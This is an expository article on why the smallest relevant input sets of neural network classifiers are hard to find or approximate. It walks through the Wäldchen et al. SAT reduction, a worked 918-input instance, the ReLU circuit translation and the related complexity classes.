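# Why the smallest relevant input sets of neural networks are hard to find, even approximately

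## What a smallest relevant set is, and what it means to approximate it

A relevant set is a group of input components that, when held at their actual values, keep a classifier's prediction the same with high probability even if all the other components are replaced with random values. The components are pixels for an image classifier, and might be income, age and existing debt for a model that screens loan applications. A small relevant set shows a user which parts of the input were enough for the decision, so one branch of research on explaining neural networks looks for the smallest such set.

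Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) proved that this search is hard in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee, for every network and every input, an answer much better than the useless one that the whole input is relevant. To understand what this rules out and what it leaves possible, we need exact definitions of a relevant set, of approximation and of the assumption about P and NP.

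### Why small sets are worth finding

A trained network computes a prediction through thousands or millions of additions and multiplications, which people cannot read as reasons for the prediction. A common remedy is a relevance map, which gives each input component an importance score and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on what such a score means. Many applications still apply a threshold to the scores, for instance to mark tumour cells in a tissue image, and keep only the set of input components that score above it.

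Other methods start from sets directly. In logic, a prime implicant is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and removing any input from the set breaks that guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a probabilistic version in 2018, called an anchor, which is a condition under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. They prefer the anchor with the largest coverage, which is the share of inputs that satisfy the condition. When the condition fixes some bits of a uniformly random bit string, each additional fixed bit halves the coverage, so the anchor with the largest coverage also fixes the smallest set of bits.

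Researchers prefer small sets because the whole input always guarantees its own prediction but explains nothing. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, argue that the fewer components a guarantee needs, the more it reveals about the decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat this as a well-established principle. They also cite studies in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's output better than additive scores did.

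### Relevant sets

Let Φ be a classifier with d inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is also 0 or 1. Let x be the particular input whose prediction Φ(x) someone wants to explain. Choose a set S of input positions, keep the values of x on S, fill every other position by tossing a fair coin, and call the result y. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, S is a δ-relevant set if

P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S ) ≥ δ.

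The condition after the bar means that y agrees with x on S. Since coin tosses make all fill-ins equally likely, the probability is the number of fill-ins that keep the prediction divided by the number of all fill-ins. This is how Waeldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) first wrote it in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. There are 2^(d−|S|) fill-ins, where |S| is the number of members of S.

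In the strict case δ = 1, no values of the other inputs can change the prediction, and S is a sufficient set. (The literature also uses the names sufficient reason, abductive explanation and implicant.)

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that takes eight bits and outputs 1 if they contain three zeros in a row. On the input 01000010 it outputs 1, because positions 3 to 6 hold zeros. Fixing positions 3, 4 and 5 guarantees this output, and so does fixing positions 4, 5 and 6. No other set of three or fewer positions is sufficient, because if all the free positions are ones, the output is 1 only when three adjacent positions are fixed to zero. The smallest sufficient set therefore has three positions, and there are two sets of that size.

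Lower thresholds permit smaller sets. For this classifier and this input, counting the fill-ins gives:

| Positions held fixed | Fill-ins that keep the output at 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 107 of 256 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 75 of 128 | 0.59 |
| 3, 4 | 50 of 64 | 0.78 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 32 of 32 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 18 of 32 | 0.56 |

No single position does better than position 3, and no pair does better than positions 3 and 4. The smallest relevant set therefore has two inputs at a threshold of 0.75 and three at a threshold of 0.8.

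In the last row of the table, adding position 2 to positions 3 and 4 cuts the probability from 0.78 to 0.56, because position 2 holds a one, which interrupts any run of zeros. Relevance is therefore not monotone, meaning a larger set can be less relevant than a smaller set inside it. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this to a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. The cat's pixels support the prediction "cat", and adding the dog's pixels weakens that support. Sufficient sets don't have this complication, because a guarantee that holds for all values of the free inputs still holds when some of them are fixed.

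The free inputs could be drawn from realistic data instead of filled in by coin toss. The argument against this is that realistic data can hide a model's faults. For example, a faulty boat detector may have learned to recognise water instead of boats. If realistic fill-ins always put water around a boat, the boat's pixels alone keep the prediction stable, and the detector appears to work. With fill-ins that ignore the link between boats and water, the prediction stays stable only when the set includes the water, which exposes the fault.

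Even so, Wäldchen and colleagues do not regard a smallest set as a full explanation. They claim that a good explanation should contain one, so that a user can conclude that the prediction will very probably stay the same as long as these inputs do. The set alone is incomplete because an input with redundant evidence has several smallest sets, as the eight-bit string does, and a slight change in δ can replace a smallest set with another that shares no inputs with it.

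### Checking a set, shrinking a set, finding the smallest

"Finding a relevant set" can mean several computational tasks, and results about one of them often fail for another.

The simplest task is to check whether a given set S is δ-relevant. The obvious method is to try every fill-in, but 100 free inputs have more than 10^30 fill-ins, so even this check can be infeasible for a general classifier.

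A more ambitious task is to find an irreducible set, which is a relevant set none of whose proper subsets is relevant (the literature says subset-minimal). A prime implicant is an irreducible sufficient set. The most ambitious task is to find a smallest set, a relevant set with the fewest inputs of all relevant sets (cardinally minimal in the literature). Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can be enormously larger than the smallest. Take the classifier

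x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND xd)

on the input that consists of ones only. Position 1 alone is a sufficient set. Positions 2 to d together are also sufficient, and they are irreducible, because once any of them is free it can take the value 0 while x1 does the same. One irreducible set has a single member and the other has d − 1.

At δ = 1, a short procedure finds an irreducible set, provided that one can check whether a set is sufficient. The procedure, described in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022), starts from the whole input, removes a position if the remaining set is still sufficient, and stops when no position can be removed. This works because of monotonicity, which ensures that if removing any single position breaks the guarantee, removing several breaks it too. However, the procedure doesn't control the size of the set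 it finds. In the example above, removing position 1 first leads to the set with d − 1 members, while removing position 2 first leads to the set with one.

Below δ = 1, even the correctness argument fails. Arenas and colleagues give a three-bit example in which the classifier outputs 0 exactly when two of the bits are 1, so it outputs 1 on the input 111. Freeing any one bit lowers the probability of output 1 to 1/2, because one of the two fill-ins contains exactly two ones. Freeing all three bits gives a probability of 5/8, because five of the eight fill-ins keep the output at 1. At δ = 5/8 the empty set is therefore relevant, but the procedure cannot remove any single position from the full set, so it returns all three.

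### Two ways to settle for less

Exact thresholds create a difficulty that has little to do with explanation. Suppose one set keeps the prediction on exactly 80 percent of its fill-ins and another falls short of that by a single fill-in out of 2^100. No user would care about the difference, and no feasible number of random samples would detect it. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a tolerance, the probability margin γ, which is at least 0 and smaller than δ. With a margin, a size k counts as a correct answer if it meets two conditions:

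- some set with k members keeps the prediction with probability at least δ − γ;
- no set with fewer than k members is δ-relevant.

For the three-zeros classifier with δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, both 2 and 3 are correct answers. The set of positions 3 and 4 reaches 0.78, which is above the relaxed threshold of 0.75, and no set with fewer than three members reaches 0.8. With γ = 0, only the exact smallest size is correct. A larger γ can only make the problem easier, because every answer that is correct for a smaller γ remains correct. A hardness proof that allows a margin is therefore stronger than one that needs exact probabilities.

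The other concession concerns size. An algorithm has approximation factor c if the size k that it returns always satisfies

k* ≤ k ≤ c · k*,

where k* is the size of a smallest set. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, use this definition, and the 2021 paper adapts it to the margin by asking that k lie within factor c of some correct size. If the smallest set has 10 members, an algorithm with factor 2 returns at most 20. "Always" covers every classifier and every input. An algorithm that finds near-perfect sets on a million photographs and fails badly on one contrived circuit does not have a small approximation factor, however useful it may be.

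A trivial algorithm returns all d inputs without computing anything. This answer is always relevant, because no inputs are left free to change the prediction. The smallest size k* counts as at least 1 in this problem, so d ≤ d · k* and the approximation factor is at most d. The factor is exactly d in the OR example above, where the smallest set has one member.

A useful algorithm must achieve a factor between 1, which means solving the problem exactly, and d. For networks, the main theorem rules out nearly all of this range, since it excludes the factor d^(1−α) for every constant α above 0. For example, this factor is about 4,000 when d = 10,000 and α = 0.1.

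### What "unless P = NP" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible and slower ones, such as trying all 2^n combinations of n bits, as infeasible. The class P consists of the yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP consists of the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Anyone who has such an assignment can check it by substitution, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can find one for every formula that has one.

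A reduction efficiently translates instances of one problem into instances of another while preserving the answer. If SAT reduces to some problem, a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve SAT, because we could translate the formula and run the algorithm on the result. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. SAT is NP-complete, so reducing SAT to a new problem proves that the new problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would then give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, so P would equal NP. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. "No polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP" means that finding one would disprove this belief.

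Since P and NP contain yes/no problems, researchers usually ask whether, for a given number k, there is a δ-relevant set with at most k members. A proof that this question is hard also shows that finding a smallest set is hard, because knowing the smallest size answers the question for every k. For general networks, the exact question is probably harder than anything in NP. A proposed set S would be a short proof that the answer is yes, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can check whether S is δ-relevant.

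The theorem on relevant sets, like other results that assume only P ≠ NP, is unaffected by the recent refutation of a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, 3-SAT, in which the formula is an AND of ORs of three variables or their negations, requires 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that needs about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow relates in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. For large n, this is below 2^(cn) for every fixed c above 0, but still far above any polynomial. Results that rest on the exponential time hypothesis have therefore lost their support.

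### From logic circuits to neural networks

Reductions from SAT naturally produce Boolean circuits, which are functions of 0/1 inputs built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A further step carries the hardness over to neural networks. Many networks use neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. On inputs that are 0 or 1, such neurons can reproduce each gate exactly:

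- NOT x is ReLU(1 − x);
- x1 AND x2 is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1;
- x1 OR x2 is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which is 0 only if both inputs are 0.

Wäldchen and colleagues draw the translation for the circuit (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3). The corresponding network is

1 − ReLU( 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x3) ).

Its first layer has two neurons, one for the AND and one for the NOT, and the outer expression combines them with an OR. On the input (1, 0, 1), both neurons output 0, so the network correctly outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. On (1, 1, 0), both neurons output 1, so the outer ReLU maps −1 to 0 and the network outputs 1. All weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1, so the translation does not depend on extreme numbers.

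Barceló and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time procedure turns any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network. The procedure replaces the gates one by one. A single neuron can compute even an AND of n inputs, as ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)). The procedure also adds neurons to carry signals through layers they would otherwise skip, and gives weight 0 to connections that the standard layout requires but the circuit lacks. Macdonald and colleagues note that a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of neurons are enough for the circuits in the theorem on relevant sets.

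Whether a set is relevant depends only on the output for each input. The circuit and its network agree on every 0/1 input, so they have the same relevant sets at every threshold, and the same smallest size. An algorithm that approximated smallest sets for all ReLU networks could do so for all Boolean circuits, within the same factor, by first translating each circuit into a network. So if the problem is hard to approximate for circuits, it is also hard to approximate for networks. This reasoning applies only to models that can imitate arbitrary circuits at reasonable size. Decision trees and single-layer linear classifiers are not known to have that ability, so the argument doesn't cover them.

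## Neural networks with random fill-in: the theorem and its proof

The central hardness result for relevant sets is Theorem 2.5 in the 2021 paper by Wäldchen and colleagues. Let the threshold δ and the constant α be any numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and let γ be any probability margin with 0 ≤ γ < δ. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of a smallest δ-relevant set with margin γ to within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of inputs. The theorem is about Boolean circuits, but it extends to neural networks because circuits can be translated into ReLU networks.

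Each choice of δ, γ and α defines a separate problem, and the theorem shows that all of them are hard, even when the margin γ is large. With δ = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, for example, an algorithm may accept sets that keep the prediction on just 1 percent of the fill-ins. Setting γ = 0 gives the special case of an exact threshold, for which Macdonald and colleagues give a shorter proof.

The proof is a reduction from SAT. It turns a logical formula into a classifier and an input whose smallest relevant set is small if the formula is satisfiable and contains almost every input variable if it isn't. An algorithm with a good approximation factor would have to return clearly different sizes in the two cases, so it could be used to decide SAT.

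### Turning a formula into a classifier

Take a formula F that is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. A small example with three variables is

F = (a OR b) AND (NOT b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR c).

Exactly two assignments satisfy it: a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.

In SAT, one chooses a value for each variable, whereas in the relevant set problem the values are given by the input x and one chooses only which positions to hold fixed. To make these choices correspond, Wäldchen and colleagues let x be all ones, so that holding an input fixed sets it to 1. Leaving an input free should set it to 0, but free inputs are filled in at random, and each is 0 only half the time. If a satisfying assignment contains 50 zeros, the 50 corresponding free inputs are all 0 with probability 2^(−50).

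The remedy is to replace each variable by an AND of q new inputs, which we can call its copies. If all q copies are fixed at 1, their AND is certainly 1. If all of them are free, their AND is 1 only when every coin toss gives 1, which has probability 2^(−q). Freeing all the copies therefore sets the variable to 0 almost always. For a formula with n variables, the proof uses

q = ⌈log₂( n / (1 − δ) )⌉

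copies of each, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the example with δ = 0.9, log₂ 30 is about 4.9, so q = 5, and the AND of five free copies is 0 with probability 31/32. The number of copies grows slowly with the formula: at the same threshold, a million variables need only 24 copies each.

δ must be below 1 because no finite number of coin tosses is certain to include a 0. At δ = 1, this formula would divide by zero.

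The copies alone are not enough for the proof. If F is unsatisfiable, a classifier built only from F and the copies outputs 0 on every input, so even the empty set is relevant. Unsatisfiable formulas then have the smallest relevant sets, which is the opposite of what the proof requires. Some satisfiable formulas also cause a problem. In the example, setting a, b and c to 1 violates the clause (NOT b OR NOT c), so the prediction on the all-ones input would be 0, and the relevant sets would be those that keep F false.

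Wäldchen and colleagues solve both problems with padding inputs, which are extra inputs joined by one large AND. The complete classifier is

Φ = F(A₁, …, Aₙ) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_(m′+p)),

where Aᵢ is the AND of the q copies of variable i, and v₁ to v_(m′+p) are the padding inputs. The number p depends on the relaxed threshold δ − γ:

p = ⌊log₂( 1 / (δ − γ) )⌋ + 1,

where the brackets now mean rounding down. The number m′ remains open for the moment. With k′ = nq copies in total, the classifier has d = k′ + m′ + p inputs.

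On the all-ones input, the padding AND is 1, so Φ outputs 1 for every formula. Fixing a few inputs can preserve this output by making F true through the copies, but this requires a satisfying assignment. For any formula, we can also preserve the output by fixing padding inputs, but we must fix nearly all of them.

### Satisfiable formulas have small relevant sets

Suppose that F has a satisfying assignment. Let S contain all copies of the variables that the assignment sets to 1, and nothing else. S has at most k′ = nq members. (If the assignment consists of zeros only, S is empty and its size counts as 1.)

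With S fixed, every variable that should be 1 is certainly 1. A variable that should be 0 goes wrong only if all q of its free copies come up 1, which has probability 2^(−q). There are at most n such variables, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any variable goes wrong is therefore at most

n · 2^(−q) ≤ 1 − δ,

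where the inequality follows from the choice of q. With probability at least δ, all variables take the values of the satisfying assignment, F is true and Φ outputs 1. So S is δ-relevant, at the full threshold and without any help from the margin.

In the example, the assignment a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 leads to a set of ten inputs, the copies of a and c. To keep the prediction, b must come out as 0, which has probability 31/32, or about 0.97. The assignment a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 leads to a smaller set, the five copies of b. Here a and c must both come out as 0, which has probability (31/32)², or about 0.94, still above 0.9.

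Adding the five copies of b to the ten-member set makes all three variables 1, so F is false and the output is 1 only if every padding input happens to be 1. This reduces the probability from 0.97 to almost 0. Wäldchen and colleagues remark that the proof depends on this failure of monotonicity. In a formula without negations, setting more variables to 1 could never make a true formula false, so fixing every copy would always be the best choice and no search would be needed. SAT is hard because we have to find which variables must be 0, which in the classifier means finding which inputs to leave free.

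### Unsatisfiable formulas have only huge ones

Adding the clauses (NOT a OR b OR NOT c) and (a OR NOT b OR c) makes the example unsatisfiable, because each excludes a different one of its two satisfying assignments.

If F is unsatisfiable, it is false whatever values the copies take, so Φ outputs 1 only when all m′ + p padding inputs are 1. Any set of at most m′ inputs leaves at least p padding inputs free, and the probability that these are all 1 is at most 2^(−p). This is less than δ − γ by the definition of p, so no such set is (δ − γ)-relevant.

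Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas now differ in both set size and probability: a satisfiable formula has a set of at most k′ inputs that reaches probability δ, while for an unsatisfiable one no set of up to m′ inputs reaches even δ − γ. So the problem remains hard even with a margin in the probability. Random sampling can estimate the probability for any single set well enough to tell δ from δ − γ, but it is hard to know which set to test.

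### Choosing the amount of padding

The argument so far holds for any m′ ≥ k′ that grows at most polynomially in n. We now choose m′ large enough that any algorithm with approximation factor d^(1−α) distinguishes the two kinds of formula.

Let k be the size that such an algorithm returns. By definition, k is at least some correct size and at most d^(1−α) times that size. If F is satisfiable, a δ-relevant set with at most k′ members exists, and no correct size can exceed the size of a δ-relevant set. The correct size is therefore at most k′, and k is at most k′ · d^(1−α). If F is unsatisfiable, a correct size must belong to some (δ − γ)-relevant set, and all of those have more than m′ members, so k exceeds m′. The number k thus reveals whether F is satisfiable, provided that

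k′ · d^(1−α) < m′.

Adding padding increases both sides of this inequality, because d includes m′. But the left side grows only like m′^(1−α), so the right side overtakes it eventually. Wäldchen and colleagues choose

m′ = ⌈ max( 2k′(k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)), (2k′)^(1/α) + 1 ) ⌉.

To check that this is enough, recall that d = k′ + m′ + p. Since the exponent 1 − α lies between 0 and 1, the power of a sum is at most the sum of the powers, and so

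k′ · d^(1−α) ≤ k′ · m′^(1−α) + k′ · (k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)).

Because m′ is greater than (2k′)^(1/α), m′^α is greater than 2k′. The term k′ · m′^(1−α) equals m′ · k′ / m′^α, so it is less than m′/2. Because m′ is at least 2k′(k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)), the other term is at most m′/2. The two terms therefore sum to less than m′, as required.

The construction also takes polynomial time, because for a constant α, m′ is bounded by a fixed power of k′, and k′ is only about n log n. The supposed algorithm could therefore be used to decide SAT in polynomial time by building Φ from the formula, translating Φ into a network, running the algorithm on the network and the all-ones input, and comparing the answer with m′. The formula is satisfiable if the answer is below m′ and unsatisfiable if it is above. Since SAT is NP-complete, P would equal NP, which completes the proof.

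### An instance with 918 inputs

The example formulas have three variables. With δ = 0.9, γ = 0.4 and α = 1/2, the construction gives these numbers:

- q = 5 copies of each variable, so k′ = 15;
- p = 2, because the relaxed threshold is 0.5 and log₂ 2 = 1;
- m′ = 901, the larger of 30² + 1 = 901 and 30 · (√15 + √2), which is about 159;
- d = 15 + 901 + 2 = 918 inputs, of which 903 are padding.

An algorithm with factor d^(1/2) may overshoot by a factor of √918, or about 30.3. Every satisfiable formula with three variables has a relevant set of at most 15 inputs, so the algorithm returns at most 454. The smallest relevant set for the three-clause formula has five inputs, so the algorithm returns at most 151 for that formula.

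The five-clause formula is unsatisfiable. Any set of 901 inputs leaves at least two padding inputs free, so it keeps the prediction with probability at most 1/4, below the relaxed threshold of 0.5. A set of 902 padding inputs leaves one free and reaches exactly 0.5, and all 903 padding inputs together reach 1. The correct size is therefore 902 for the relaxed threshold and 903 for the original one, and the algorithm must return at least 902. For either kind of formula, the answer cannot fall between 455 and 901, so comparing it with 901 decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

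The trivial answer of 918 is less than 2 percent too large for the five-clause formula but more than 180 times too large for the three-clause formula.

The construction in the three-variable example works for formulas of every size, and the following table shows how the numbers change with size. The last column gives the largest answer that an algorithm with factor d^(1−α) could return for a satisfiable formula. For an unsatisfiable formula, the answer is always at least m′ + 1.

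| Variables | δ | γ | α | q | k′ | p | m′ | Inputs d | Largest answer if satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 901 | 918 | 454 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1/2 | 9 | 27 | 7 | 2,917 | 2,951 | 1,466 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 810,001 | 810,018 | 405,006 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 4,000,001 | 4,001,003 | 2,000,250 |

A strict threshold with a huge margin adds few inputs. A smaller α adds many more, because m′ grows like (2k′)^(1/α). At α = 0.1, a formula with three variables would need about 590 trillion padding inputs. The growth is still polynomial in the size of the formula, because the exponent 1/α = 10 is the same for every formula.

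### Even the size is out of reach

The theorem applies even to algorithms that return only a number and don't produce a relevant set of that size. The proof never uses such a set. Finding a small relevant set is at least as hard, because counting its inputs gives the number.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, restates the result without mentioning approximation algorithms. For every constant ε above 0, he explains, it is NP-hard to distinguish the following situations:

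- some set of at most d^ε inputs keeps the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε;
- every set that keeps the prediction with probability at least ε contains at least d − d^ε inputs.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the problem is to tell whether some set of ten inputs keeps the prediction on three quarters of the fill-ins, or no set of fewer than 9,990 inputs keeps it on even one quarter. A user who asks whether a decision has any short explanation is posing a question of this kind, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always answer it unless P = NP.

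### Which factors the theorem rules out

The theorem excludes the factor d^(1−α) for every constant α between 0 and 1, so it excludes d^0.9 and d^0.99, for example. It also excludes constant multiples of these factors, since 1,000 · d^0.9 falls below d^0.95 once d is large enough. But it doesn't exclude d/2, d/1,000 or d/log d, all of which eventually exceed d^(1−α) for any such α. Some of these factors are achievable. If γ is above 0, a randomised algorithm that tests all sets of up to c inputs reaches the factor d/(c + 1) for any constant c. The theorem is therefore slightly weaker than some descriptions of it. Wäldchen and colleagues sometimes summarise it as excluding every factor "better than the trivial factor d", and Macdonald and colleagues write of "any non-trivial approximation factor".

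More padding would not close this gap. The proof separates sets of up to k′ inputs from sets that contain nearly all d inputs, so the largest factor it can exclude is about d/k′. Excluding d/log₂ d would require k′ < log₂ d, and hence d > 2^k′. Writing down a classifier with so many inputs would take exponential time, so the reduction would no longer be efficient. A different proof might still exclude this factor.

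These results describe growth as d increases, and the order of the factors can be different at realistic sizes. For a million inputs, d/log₂ d is about 50,000 and d^0.9 is about 250,000. Only when d passes roughly 5 × 10^17 does d/log₂ d become larger than d^0.9. The theorem shows that no efficient algorithm stays within a factor of d^0.9 on all networks of all sizes, but an engineer cannot use it to determine which factor is achievable at d = 1,000,000.

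### Worst cases and randomised algorithms

The theorem shows that any efficient algorithm must exceed the factor d^(1−α) on some instance, but not how often this happens. The instances in the proof are also unusual. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier outputs 1 only when hundreds of particular inputs are all 1, and the input to be explained is one of these rare cases. Nothing suggests that training on photographs or loan applications produces such a network. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) themselves stress that a worst-case analysis does not make the task impossible in practice. They point out that many nonlinear optimisation problems are NP-hard in general, yet people routinely solve them on ordinary computers.

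The worst case still matters to anyone who wants a guarantee. An algorithm that usually finds small sets may return 400 inputs for some prediction. Without further knowledge about the network, the user cannot tell whether the network relied on all 400 or the algorithm missed a set of five.

The theorem also assumes an algorithm that makes no random choices, which is a real restriction because the natural way to test a set is to sample random fill-ins. Suppose a polynomial-time randomised algorithm returned a size within factor d^(1−α) with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. The same reduction would then give a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that decides SAT correctly with probability at least 2/3, and taking the majority answer over repeated runs would make errors as rare as desired. All of NP would therefore lie inside BPP, the class of yes/no problems that polynomial-time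 randomised algorithms can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every instance.

So the matching assumption for randomised algorithms is that NP is not contained in BPP. This is formally stronger than P ≠ NP, because every problem in P is also in BPP. Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions.

### Other fill-ins and other models

The proof uses coin tosses in two steps, to make free copies behave like zeros and to make free padding inputs fail. Both steps need a new argument if the fill-ins follow another distribution. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the hardness carries over to anchors under many of the distributions people use to perturb an input.

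Wäldchen and colleagues also relate the problem to a 2019 definition by Khosravi and colleagues, which requires the prediction to stay the same on average over the fill-ins. For a classifier with 0/1 outputs and coin-toss fill-ins, this is the search for a small 1/2-relevant set, except that Khosravi and colleagues restrict the search to inputs that individually support the prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results also hold for this version.

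Extending the theorem to other models that can imitate circuits is easier. Bayesian networks, which use tables of conditional probabilities to describe how random variables depend on one another, can do this because such a table can hold the truth table of a logic gate. For ReLU networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) states the result as a lemma. It derives the factor d^(1−ε) from a hardness result for classifiers that are ANDs of clauses, which it credits to Wäldchen and colleagues. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) also cites Theorem 2.5 as the known limit for general classifiers such as neural networks.

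### Limits on depth, weights and width

One might hope to escape the theorem by allowing only simple networks, for example those with few layers or small weights. This doesn't work: the hard instances need only a constant number of layers, as mentioned earlier, and Wäldchen and colleagues add that bounded weights are enough. One way to see this is to build Φ from neurons of the form ReLU(1 − s), where s is a sum of values that are 0 or 1. Such a neuron outputs 1 if every term of the sum is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. Six layers are enough:

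1. One neuron per input computes its negation.
2. One neuron per variable adds up the negated copies and so computes the AND of the copies. Another neuron does the same for the padding inputs.
3. One neuron per variable computes the negation of its value, and others pass the original values on.
4. One neuron per clause adds up the variables and negated variables in that clause, and outputs 1 if the clause is violated.
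5. One neuron adds up the outputs for the clauses and outputs 1 if none is violated, which means that F is true.
6. One neuron outputs 1 if both F and the padding AND are 0. The network's output is 1 minus this value.

Additional neurons in the second through fifth layers pass on the values that later layers need. All weights are −1, 0 or 1, all added constants are 0 or 1, and the number of layers is the same for formulas of every size. Any limit that allows six layers and weights of size 1 therefore also allows the hard instances. Wäldchen and colleagues think a limit strict enough to exclude them would defeat the purpose of using neural networks. They see more hope in subtler restrictions that reflect the network's training data, but say researchers don't yet understand these well enough.

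These networks are shallow but very wide, with at least d neurons in their first layer. Limiting the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, is therefore a separate restriction. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) examines the opposite extreme, networks with many layers but only three or four neurons in each. Their input is a single real number x between 0 and 1, which encodes a whole assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

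The encoding leaves out the digits 0 and 2 because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from one digit to another at a single point. Numbers with leading digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those with leading digit 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the function can change value over the gap between them. This lets the network extract the digits one at a time. It carries two numbers from layer to layer, the encoded assignment and a record of which clauses have failed, and uses the third neuron for intermediate calculations. Its depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses. The network outputs the number of clauses the assignment violates.

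From this construction, Bournez and colleagues derive several hardness results for width 3:

- Counting the encoded assignments on which the network outputs 0 is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.
- Deciding whether the network outputs 0 on more than half of them is as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula.
- Approximating the smallest output is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses and any constant η above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest output to within (1/16 − η) · m, unless P = NP.

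These results apply when x is one of the numbers that encode an assignment. If x can be any real number between 0 and 1, Bournez and colleagues need a fourth neuron per layer to prove that the smallest output is hard to approximate. They leave the counting and majority questions open for this case.

None of these results is about relevant sets. With a single real input, there is no choice of which inputs to hold fixed, so there is no approximation factor like the one in Theorem 2.5. The counting results are the most closely related, because checking whether a given set is relevant also means counting the fill-ins that produce a certain output. They show that such counting can be hard even in a network with three neurons per layer, but they do not determine how well an algorithm could approximate the smallest relevant set of a narrow network.

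## Exact probabilities and probabilities with a margin

An algorithm that searches for a smallest relevant set has to choose among a huge number of candidate sets and, for each candidate, determine what share of the fill-ins keep the prediction. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes these two difficulties as a combinatorial search and a counting task. A probability margin makes the counting easy, because random samples are then accurate enough, but it leaves the search as hard as before.

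### The classes PP and NP^PP

The class PP (probabilistic polynomial time) captures the counting task. A yes/no problem is in PP if some polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is "yes". The standard example is Maj-Sat, which asks whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. An algorithm for Maj-Sat picks a random assignment and answers "yes" if that assignment satisfies the formula.

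PP resembles BPP, but the two differ greatly in power. An algorithm for a BPP problem is right at least two thirds of the time, so running it a few times makes the answer reliable. An algorithm for a PP problem that tosses n coins may answer "yes" with a probability only 2^(−n) above 1/2, and no feasible number of runs would reliably detect so small a difference.

PP also contains NP. To decide whether a formula F is satisfiable, add a new variable t and ask whether more than half of all assignments satisfy F OR t. The half with t true always satisfy it, so the answer is "yes" exactly when some assignment satisfies F.

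NP^PP combines the two difficulties. In this class, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check using a subroutine that solves PP problems instantly. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) introduced E-Maj-Sat, a standard complete problem for NP^PP. Given a formula and a number k, the problem is to decide whether one can choose values for the first k variables so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables satisfy the formula. The paper studies planning under uncertainty, where a planner chooses actions whose outcomes are random. Finding a relevant set has the same structure, since one chooses which inputs to include and the remaining inputs are filled in at random.

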